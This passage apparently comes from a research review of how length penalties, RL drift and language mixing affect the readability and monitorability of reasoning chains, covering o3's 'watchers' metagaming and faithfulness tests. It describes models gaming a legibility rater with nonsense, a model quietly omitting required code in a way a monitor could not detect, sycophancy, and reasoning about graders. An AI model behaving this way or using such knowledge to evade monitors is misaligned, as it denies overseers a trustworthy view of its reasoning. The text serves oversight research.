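| Before training | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
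| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

With a length penalty of α = 0.1, the model used 30% fewer tokens and lost about one percentage point of accuracy on MATH500. Stronger penalties cut tokens mostly on easy problems. At α = 0.2, the model used 85% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 30% fewer on AIME. The AIME accuracies come from 30 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

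Some of the original text was unnecessary. When the untrained model was asked for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page that brought in apples, blocks, Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms and Roman numerals. After training with α = 0.4, the model only identified the two numbers and added them in its reasoning.

### Token limits and shared budgets

A simpler method is to cut every rollout off at a fixed limit during training. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 only if the correct answer appeared within the limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, correct solutions of 500 and 1,900 tokens earn the same reward and one of 2,100 earns nothing, so the model has no reason to shorten a solution that already fits comfortably. Starting with a very low limit can reduce accuracy, so Hou and colleagues also tried lowering the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000.

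In one example, the problem is to find the fewest miles Suzanne can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. The original model used 453 tokens to interpret the question. It reached its 2,000-token limit before working out that starting on a later day saves one walk, and it answered 40. The trained model interpreted the question in 166 tokens and had enough left to reach the correct answer, 36. Training did not make the limit a fixed rule, though, since the trained models still wrote more than 5,000 tokens on average for AIME problems.

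Under a hard token limit, the model learns nothing from a group if every rollout reaches the limit before its answer, because every reward is zero. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these failures by making three problems share one budget of 8,000 tokens. The model solves them in order, and the accuracy reward is the fraction it answers correctly. If four rollouts give 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers, their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the model can learn from the comparison even though no rollout finished all three problems.

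The shared budget discourages waste without penalizing each token. Suppose rechecking the first problem raises the chance of solving it by 10 percentage points. With tokens to spare, the expected reward rises by 0.1/3, or about 0.03. But if the recheck uses the tokens needed for a third problem that the model would have solved half the time, the expected reward falls by (0.5 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.13.

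This also reduces the number of tokens used in each training step. Compared with ordinary GRPO with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues used 82% fewer with a 4-billion-parameter model and 79% fewer with an 8-billion-parameter one. They did not measure how many tokens each method needs to reach the same accuracy, so the total reduction could be smaller if their method needs more steps.

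### When shortening fails

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, report a much worse result for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. For every token, they subtracted a fixed 0.005 from the reward. After 50 steps, answers to GSM8K problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The table compares this with the more successful methods.

| Method and model | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
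|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% → 57.4% | 10,355 → 3,574 |
| Hou and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% → 63.2% | 5,914 → 3,370 |
| Hou and colleagues, QwQ-32B | 85.6% → 82.4% | 8,763 → 4,494 |
| Yang and colleagues, 4B model | 75.3% → 77.7% | 15,336 → 11,914 |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B model | 68.8% → 69.7% | 13,042 → 9,891 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78 → 29 |

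The rows come from different tests, so only the changes in accuracy can be compared. Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages and then averaged the results over four sets of mathematics problems, while Yang and colleagues averaged theirs over nine.

The failure came from the reward formula. Training raised the average reward, as it was meant to, from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209. Because the fixed penalty per token also applies to wrong answers, giving up quickly earns a higher reward than a long failed attempt. Arora and Zanette's formula instead gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whatever its length.

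The effect of shortening also depends on the chain's original length, since a chain of 78 tokens has little that can be cut, while one of 10,000 may contain several unnecessary checks. Xie and colleagues present the length penalty as a weak alternative to their own method, which moves some of the reasoning out of the text, and a smaller penalty would presumably have done less damage. But even the safer formula can fail. *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with Arora and Zanette's reward and α = 0.9, its GSM8K answers shrank to about 1% of their original length and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 16.1%.

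Moderate shortening reduces accuracy only slightly, but somewhat more than the best rows in the table suggest. The one model that improved under ThinkPrune had learned only by imitation, so it could still benefit from RL of any kind. The two that had already been through RL lost 2.5 and 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues likewise compared accuracy with the models they started from, rather than with the same models after ordinary GRPO.

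### Are longer chains easier to monitor?

Even when a model can skip a step in its chain of thought without losing accuracy, an overseer may have needed to see that step. The broadest study of this question is OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It comprises 13 evaluations of three kinds, in 24 environments.

In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. For instance, they can add a hint to a question and, if the model's answer changes, see whether the monitor finds evidence of the hint in the chain. Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the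 model used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict a property of the result that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of actual cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. OpenAI calls the product of the two rates g-mean², because it is the square of their geometric mean. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs cheat. A monitor that catches 40 of the 50 and clears 855 of the 950 honest programs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that clears every program is right 95% of the time but scores 0 × 1 = 0, so a monitor cannot score well just because cheating is rare.

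Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor by this standard. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than seeing only the model's actions and final answer. But monitorability was very low on at least one test, Scruples, which examines whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling a user what the user wants to hear.

OpenAI ran the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks, and found that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. This is a reason for concern as newer models such as GPT-6 Astra write shorter chains. But it doesn't establish that a length penalty makes a model harder to monitor. Training a model to think briefly is different from changing its effort setting, because training can change which steps the model leaves out.

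### What reinforcement learning did to monitorability

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large RL runs. It rose during the early steps and then changed little. One possible reason for the rise is that RL selects for chains that help the model reach a good answer, so useful reasoning ends up in the text.

OpenAI gives several reasons why RL could still do harm. Limits on time or tokens encourage a model to reason less. A model may also get high rewards more easily by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end badly, even if nobody penalises the chain itself. And random noise in the updates could make the reasoning drift. None of this had a large effect in the two runs, but OpenAI warns that they are only two data points and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

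This is reassuring about RLVR as OpenAI practised it in 2025. It is weaker evidence about runs with a strong length penalty, because the study did not compare otherwise identical runs with and without one.

### The extra compute for a readable chain

A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in the text. To measure the effect, OpenAI pre-trained a family of models whose compute differed by a factor of about 100, trained them all with RL on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and ran each at several levels of effort. It then compared their monitorability at equal capability.

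A small model that thought for a long time could often match a large model that thought briefly, and its chain was easier to monitor. The drawback was that the small model needed more compute in total. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, while a model with 20 billion needs 15,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large model needs

2 × 100 billion × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations,

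and the small one needs

2 × 20 billion × 15,000 = 6 × 10¹⁴.

The developer would use 50% more computation and get a chain 7.5 times as long. OpenAI calls this kind of tradeoff a "monitorability tax". For a developer with a fixed compute budget, the tax is a slight loss of capability in exchange for a model that is much easier to monitor. Users may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account.

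The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tradeoff might differ on unfamiliar tasks.

Asking a model follow-up questions may give a monitor more reasoning to read. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it questions such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The model could still see its original reasoning, and it wrote a new chain of thought before replying. Giving this new chain to the monitor improved its predictions, especially when the model had thought only briefly at first. The reply alone helped less, and OpenAI reports that the models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user. Developers could use fewer tokens by asking such questions only about suspicious cases, instead of having the model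 reason at length every time. These results are preliminary because OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question.

### Side effects of a length penalty

Two researchers tested the effect of length penalties more directly. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward. Then they gave the models multiple-choice questions on other subjects, with and without a hint such as a professor's opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer, they counted the chain as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason.

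Models trained with a stronger length penalty were more faithful. The more the training shortened a model's mathematics, the more often its chain of thought mentioned the hints it had relied on. This can be only partly explained by the original model's shorter chains already being more faithful and training making such chains more common. When the researchers compared chains of similar length, the penalised models were still more faithful than the original Qwen3-4B. For the strongest penalty they examined, about 59% of the improvement remained after allowing for length, and they could not explain why.

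The result depends on what counts as faithful. A model might mention the professor's opinion in its chain of thought, insist that it is reasoning independently, and then give the professor's answer anyway. An earlier test, which searched for words such as "professor", would have counted this as faithful. By that measure, length penalties made models less faithful, and the two researchers largely reproduced the finding. Their own stricter measure seems closer to what an overseer wants to know. But moving the hint to a different place in the prompt changed the rates considerably, so this kind of test is fragile.

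Other side effects were less welcome. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the errors. The original model checked the text word by word and succeeded in 94% of attempts. After training with α = 0.4, it succeeded in 84%. In half of its failures, the trained model began with a plan to check paragraph by paragraph and then found no errors. With 100 attempts per model, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is not conclusive. Asking the model to work step by step restored the word-by-word check.

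In another task, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return all of the code. A heavily penalised version often made the change and then stopped without copying out the code that followed. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model made that edit too, so the shortcut was fairly sensible, although it did not follow the instructions. It is more worrying for oversight that a second model reading the chains of thought could not detect the decision to leave code out, even though the penalised model had become better at admitting to hints.

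The penalised models also refused fraudulent requests more curtly, but a comparison on 100 ordinary conversations found no clear change. All the models were small, and the researchers could not shorten their outputs below about 15% of the original length without damaging them. Faithfulness was highest at intermediate lengths, so a stronger penalty might eventually reduce it, and a model that writes no chain shows none of its reasoning.

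These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. At a given level of training, more thinking can leave more evidence for a monitor, and training on short solutions can change how a model writes about a hint. The effect of a length penalty on monitorability depends on which behaviour the overseer is looking for.

### When more text is harder to read

Long chains can also be hard to supervise even when each sentence is legible, as on the page about 1 + 1. Someone who reads 10,000 tokens of false starts may miss the one sentence that matters. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) counts how often a model backtracks with phrases such as "Hold on...". Some backtracking is useful, but the paper warns that too much makes a chain hard to follow and may be a sign of unfaithfulness, if the model explores paths that contribute nothing to its answer.

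Dumitru and colleagues reward conciseness instead of shortness. A separate language model scores the chain from 1 for "overly verbose" to 10 for clear reasoning. In one version, the reward is this score divided by ten if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Their example compares two explanations of why someone should feed ducks on a frozen pond. Both have 24 tokens, so a length penalty would treat them alike, but the one that gives the reasons directly earns 0.8 and the one that hedges earns 0.5.

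On five sets of questions, this reward brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 49.3% accuracy with about a third of its original tokens. The original model had scored 45.3%, and a length penalty that saved a similar number of tokens gave 43.5%. A gentler length penalty came closer, matching the 49.3% accuracy with 44% of the original tokens. The choice of judge also had a large effect, and one judge led to chains only 12% of their original length. These figures show that the method saves tokens, but they don't measure whether people find the results clearer. The more concise of the two duck explanations is written in clipped English. Rewarding conciseness also does nothing in particular to preserve remarks that an overseer would find revealing but that don't help with the answer.

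Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, object that an ordinary length penalty is a "flat tax" that penalizes an essential step as much as filler. They instead penalize each token by its surprisal, −log q, where q is the probability that a separate language model assigns to the token given the earlier part of the chain but not the question. An ordinary length penalty is the special case in which that model assigns equal probability to all V tokens in its vocabulary, so each token's penalty is log V and the total for T tokens is T log V.

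A mild surprisal penalty shortened the chains of DeepScaleR-1.5B by about 24% and raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. A length penalty favors a strange abbreviation whenever it saves a token. With a surprisal penalty, however, a familiar phrase of several tokens can be penalized less than one strange token, which encourages the model to keep writing ordinary language.

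## Why does RL make the wording harder to read, and does the strange text do any work?

Unlike a surprisal penalty, a reward for correct answers does not push a model to keep writing ordinary language. If "check the list again" and "overshadow the list again" lead to 77 equally often, both earn the same reward on average, however strange the second looks to a reader.

### How wording drifts

Equal rewards do not keep the wording fixed, because training works from random samples. Suppose a model writes "overshadow" at a certain point with probability p and "check" otherwise. In a simplified version of the update, a rollout with advantage A changes the log-odds of "overshadow", log(p/(1 − p)), by

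ηA(1 − p) if the rollout contains "overshadow", or −ηAp if it contains "check",

where η is a small step size. When the advantage has nothing to do with the choice of word, the expected change is zero, but the individual changes rarely cancel exactly. GRPO scales the advantages so that A² averages 1. After n rollouts, the log-odds have therefore typically moved by about

η√(n · p(1 − p)).

With η = 0.01, p = 0.5 and 10,000 rollouts, this is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, enough to move the probability from 50% to 62% or 38%. The reward doesn't reverse this change, and more training can add to it. Genetic drift works the same way. A mutation that doesn't affect survival can still spread through a small population by chance.

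A word's meaning can drift too. Because the same network writes the chain of thought and reads it back, it can start using "watchers" for whatever is grading it. This doesn't lower the reward and only makes the text harder for outside readers to understand.

Useless text can spread because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a 10,000-token rollout repeats itself for a while but still ends with the right answer, the update makes the repetition more likely along with the useful steps.

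RL should make text that interferes with reasoning rarer, because such text appears more often in failed attempts. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, found that gibberish usually lowered the reward and declined early in RL, but could increase later when training reinforced successful rollouts that contained it. The increase occurred especially in software-engineering tasks with many turns, where a single success can reinforce a lot of irrelevant text.

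The main thing holding the wording in place is the starting model. It learned from human writing, so it rarely produces a very odd phrase, and training cannot reinforce a phrase that never appears. Developers can also penalise departures from a reference copy of the model, but this penalty may be weak. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* for the size of a departure is

q/p − log(q/p) − 1,

where p is the model's probability and q is the reference copy's. If "overshadow" has gone from q = 0.001 to p = 0.5, this comes to about 5.2. DeepSeek multiplied it by 0.001, giving a penalty of about 0.005, while advantages are typically around 1 in size. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. At each replacement q becomes equal to p, and the penalty returns to zero. Over the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training, the penalty could slow the drift but could not limit how far it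 went.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that RLVR allows a model's language to drift without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given texts, so a model that drifts far from the language of those texts does badly at the task by definition. In their experiments, drift arose specifically on new kinds of reasoning task, where the base model could not already produce the desired behaviour. A plausible reason is that on familiar tasks, RL only has to make some of the model's existing reasoning more frequent.

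They also prove that limiting drift limits the expected reward, and conclude that frontier developers may be unable to make chains easier to monitor during RLVR without harming performance. Experiments are needed to measure the performance loss in practice, and the best-known one found a small loss.

### The price of keeping to one language

DeepSeek suspected that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. To make R1 more readable, it first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Then it added a language-consistency reward during RL:

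language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain.

A chain with 180 English words out of 200 gets a language score of 0.9. Leaving aside the format reward, a correct answer with this chain earns 1.9, while a wrong answer in perfect English earns 1.0. Correctness therefore matters far more when a group contains both right and wrong answers. But if all four rollouts are correct and their language scores are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the language score, all four advantages would be zero, so this group trains the model only to avoid mixing languages.

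DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, language consistency gradually deteriorated during training. With it, consistency remained stable, accuracy in mathematics was comparable and accuracy in programming was slightly lower. DeepSeek plotted these results but did not put a number on the loss. It did publish scores for the full-size model at each stage of development:

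| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on readable examples | After RL with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The fine-tuning reduced the AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples, and RL then recovered most of those points. The final model was better than R1-Zero at programming and worse at science and olympiad problems. Too many things changed between stages for the table to isolate the effect of readable language on performance, but any harm evidently didn't stop R1 from being a strong model.

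The reward depends only on which language the words belong to, so a chain of English words used with meanings no English speaker gives them would still earn the full 1.0.

### Does mixing languages help?

The slight loss in programming suggests that the mixing may have been useful. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training that causes it. They gave models from two families 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and in English, and counted the chains that switched between the two languages. These are the results for the Chinese versions:

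| Model | Latest training stage | Problems with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with the language reward | 27.1% |

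With English prompts, none of these models mixed languages on more than 0.6% of problems, so mixing in this test nearly always meant English words appearing in Chinese reasoning. R1-Zero also mixed less than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li, Xin and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token instead of drawing one at random, which may explain the disagreement.

Mixing increased steadily across successive snapshots of another model during RL. Within groups of rollouts for the same problem, mixed chains were correct more often than unmixed ones. GRPO would therefore have reinforced mixing because it was associated with correct answers, and not just by chance.

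To test whether the mixing caused the success, researchers blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. Some switches have a clear use. For example, "undefined" is one token with a precise mathematical meaning, whereas the two usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless". But blocking English improved accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination. The model seems to switch to English habitually, even on problems where this lowers its accuracy.

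The loss of 5.6 points probably overstates the value of mixing languages, because the block forced a model that had learned to reason in two languages to continue in one, sometimes mid-sentence. A model trained from the start to use one language could learn other ways to express the same steps. In DeepSeek's experiment, where the language reward applied throughout RL, mathematics accuracy hardly changed.

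Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied language mixing more widely in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, using 14,000 chains from 17 models and prompts in 23 languages. Models often translated parts of the prompt into a language they had seen more of in training, usually English. They often reasoned mainly in Chinese when the prompt was in Arabic, Hindi or Thai.

Chains of thought that switched languages were more likely to end in a correct answer when the foreign words had the right meaning, as judged by another language model. How natural the mixture sounded and how often the language switched made no significant difference. In a later set of over 80,000 chains, however, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers.

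Erratic switching also went with wrong answers. Lin and Jurgens measured it with

burstiness = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the single-language passages. Four passages of 10 tokens each give −1, because the switches are perfectly regular. Passages of 1, 1, 1 and 37 tokens have the same mean but give about +0.2.

These are correlations, although the statistical model controlled for question difficulty and the models' overall ability. A model that is already struggling may start to switch erratically. Li, Xin and colleagues similarly noticed that QwQ sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, and then often failed anyway.

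Mixing languages is therefore partly useful for the model's reasoning and partly a habit. It is a fairly mild problem for oversight, because bilingual people and most of the language models that developers use as monitors can read the mixed text.

### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 developed odd wording that counting English words would not catch. Its chains of thought contain phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and use "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade" in unusual ways. In one transcript, a rule "overshadows" an instruction where ordinary English would use "overrides". Another uses the word as a noun in "They may test overshadow". On graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

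In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a less obvious change. They define metagaming as reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, beyond anything in the task's story. They examined successive snapshots of o3 from part of its RL training, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but as training continued, the model used them more often and increasingly meant something outside the story. In a game, for instance, a "scoreboard" could hold the players' scores, but later in training the word was more likely to mean the system grading the model.

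Such changes are hard to notice. A comparison with web text quickly picks out "illusions" and "overshadow", but Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read extensively by hand to find the new uses of words such as "watchers". A monitor looking for explicit mentions of a "grader" could miss a sentence about watchers, even though overseers most want to see this kind of reasoning. Longer chains don't fully explain the increase in metagaming. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

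Some of these habits carried over to later OpenAI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI notes that the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation, so the wrong name may not be a simple mistake. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also include the words "marinade" and "illusions", and GPT-5 sometimes writes an empty pair of quotation marks where a word should be.

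Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a different kind of drift in GPT-5.3-Codex, where 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they became more frequent when the reasoning fell into repetitive loops. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b does not use o3's vocabulary, and two published chains from GPT-5.2 contained none of it. People who have read many chains from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models report nothing as strange as o3's.

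The strange text could be an efficient private code, a leftover habit that does nothing, or damage from fine-tuning after the main RL stage.

### Is it an efficient private code?

Training rewards success, and a length penalty also rewards brevity, so a model might invent its own compact language, which should at least save tokens. One analysis checked this on chains from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. The model was solving puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As it went on, it increasingly clipped its sentences, dropping verbs and even spaces, and shortened the animals' names.

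| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of these abbreviations saves a token, and two use one more token than the words they replace. A later passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the words written out. This is what one would expect from a model imitating people's hurried notes, since "Dg" is quicker for a person to write, but it makes little sense as a code for saving tokens.

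A spelling mistake in a reasoning chain supports the same explanation. The chain contained 也不知到, which is meaningless, instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters of both phrases are pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A language model does not type phonetically, so it presumably learned the mistake from people who do.

In a more direct test, a researcher tried to make a private code emerge by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to solve mathematics problems with reasoning that did not look like mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each chain's unreadability, u, from 0 to 1. Algebra with most of the vowels removed scored 0.41, while a string of random characters scored 1. Some runs used the reward 0.5 + u(1 + c), where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another run used (0.5 + u)c.

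| Reward formula | Clear and wrong | Clear and right | Unreadable and wrong | Unreadable and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + u(1 + c) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| (0.5 + u)c | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Both formulas give the highest reward to unreadable reasoning that reaches the right answer. None of the longest runs produced such reasoning, though they lasted about 4,000 steps, each with 64 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, or roughly a billion tokens.

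With the first formula, the model exploited the simpler of two rating prompts by writing a block of nonsense before an ordinary solution. When the researcher switched to a stricter prompt that rated only the lines most like mathematics, the model wrote much the same nonsense for every problem, such as "We using the we utilize these". Its accuracy never came close to that of short runs with readable reasoning. With the second formula, the model kept its reasoning readable but sometimes repeated its last line until it ran out of space.

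The runs got stuck partly because neither reward formula makes it easy to reach a useful code through small improvements. Under the first formula, nonsense with a wrong answer gets three times the reward of a clear solution, so the model can raise its reward a lot without solving anything. Under the second, the model would have to give up working solutions to try unreadable ones that mostly fail.

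This experiment shows that a private code does not appear easily, even when training rewards it. It is weaker evidence about frontier models. The researcher warned that the model was weak, the training was small by industry standards, and different settings might have worked better. The experiment also rewarded unreadability from the start, whereas o3's words changed gradually while its reasoning continued to work.

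Some of o3's odd words carry meaning. "Watchers" referred to something recognisable, and "overshadows" sometimes replaced an ordinary verb. But such words don't necessarily save tokens. "Graders" would have meant the same as "watchers", and writing "disclaim" twice in a row uses extra tokens.

### Is it a leftover habit?

If strange text does nothing, removing it should not reduce accuracy. OpenAI does not let outsiders edit o3's chains, so the evidence is indirect. In one evaluation, "marinade" appeared 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", so it looks more like part of a habitual phrase than a word with its own meaning. One user inserted such words into a prompt and reported that o3 ignored them, while random words in the same places affected its answer. Another user repeated the test with less clear results. Both users could see only summaries of the reasoning.

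Openly available models allow better tests. A researcher known as Jozdien had DeepSeek-R1 answer 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then scored how hard each chain was to read. Many chains turned into gibberish, which seemed to show that R1 could reason in text that people could not follow.

The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited* (2026), ran the same code again but used another company's servers to run R1.

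| | Original provider | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gibberish almost disappeared and the answers improved. On the questions where the original chains were least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. The first provider was probably running the model incorrectly, in which case most of the gibberish came from a technical fault rather than RL. Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the earlier paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

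Jozdien also objected, fairly, that illegible text could be less useful than clear text and still be better than nothing. A model could then be using reasoning that its overseers cannot read, even though clearer reasoning would have worked better. The rerun did not test this. Doing so would require cutting a chain off where it becomes illegible and comparing the answers. In a related test, another researcher had the model QwQ answer from finished chains. The less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length.

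### Did later fine-tuning cause it?

The most extreme passages in o3's reasoning, such as long repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions", seem to have become common only after the main RL stage, according to a researcher who has studied the model before and after OpenAI's safety training. That training included supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought, and the researcher was surprised that the repetitions increased after it. Before the safety training, the text was less degenerate, though its words had already taken on new meanings.

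However, fine-tuning seems to have amplified habits that o3 already had. The excerpts OpenAI published from the snapshot before safety training already contain the phrases "inspect vantage" and "makes illusions".

In the results of Li, Xin and colleagues, the Qwen model mixed languages less after fine-tuning and training on human preferences, probably because the example answers were mostly in one language. The effect of fine-tuning depends on the text developers use. Fine-tuning a new model on an older model's chains of thought can pass on the older model's habits, which may be why GPT-5 shares some of o3's vocabulary.

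Each explanation therefore fits some of the text, though there is little sign of an efficient private language. Language mixing can be useful, "watchers" has a meaning that readers may miss, and the repetitive passages are probably habits that fine-tuning made worse.

### Is the problem in the text or in its readers?

In 2026, researchers argued online about whether RL on outcomes normally causes drift. One side thought that models will drift unless developers prevent it. They compared o3's early chains to notes jotted on a phone, which make sense to almost nobody but the writer, and did not predict a new language. A chain of thought can earn a reward even if nobody understands it, so it lacks the pressure that keeps language intelligible between people who speak to one another.

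They also argued that models with readable reasoning are poor evidence against their view, because developers may have trained that reasoning to be readable. DeepSeek did so with R1. Anthropic had directly trained the chains of thought of some earlier Claude models, and graders had accidentally seen part of the reasoning of some later ones.

The sceptics replied that o3 is the exception, since many other models write much clearer chains, including some that are more capable and probably had more RL. They gave particular weight to R1-Zero, which they found more readable than o3 even though DeepSeek deliberately left its reasoning alone. GPT-5 adds little independent evidence because it may have inherited o3's habits. The sceptics suspected that a flawed training setup caused o3's problems, and that a better one would improve both its reasoning and its language. They also argued that some invented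 jargon is far from a new language, and that ordinary English can be much denser than today's chains and still be readable.

The sceptics' best objection was that no observation of a finished model could refute the theory of drift if unreadable chains count as support for it and readable ones are taken to mean that the developer must have intervened. Supporters of the theory could fairly answer that the sceptics had no proof that chains stay readable without intervention, because developers seldom disclose everything they do to the chains.

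The mechanism and the snapshots of o3 make it hard to deny that outcome rewards allow a model's wording to drift. They do not show how fast a typical model would drift, and the variety among models suggests that the starting point and details of training matter a lot. A fair test would be to train copies of one near-frontier model with and without measures to keep the language readable. DeepSeek made this kind of comparison, but on a small model, and measured only language mixing.

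Readability depends partly on the reader. Different grading models gave the same chains different legibility scores, and some penalized Chinese words that made sense in context. GPT-4o also gave poor scores to some chains that were legible but hard to follow. A monitor that had learned o3's vocabulary could probably understand "watchers". But the meanings changed during a single training run, so developers would have to keep updating the monitor's glossary, and finding these few words already took a lot of reading by hand.

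## Does a model trained only on outcomes rely on the reasoning it writes?

A monitor could know what every odd word in a chain of thought means and still be misled if the text had no effect on the answer. This can happen under outcome rewards because a rollout that ends in 77 earns the same reward whether or not the model used the written reasoning to get that number.

Researchers mainly test for reliance by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes, or by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions that the model used it.

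### Cutting the chain short

In a truncation test, researchers cut the chain of thought off partway and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of the chain as it does after the full chain, the other nine tenths did not change the answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Reasoning Theater* on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations. For comparison, they had another language model read the chain up to the same point and judge whether the chain had reached an answer.

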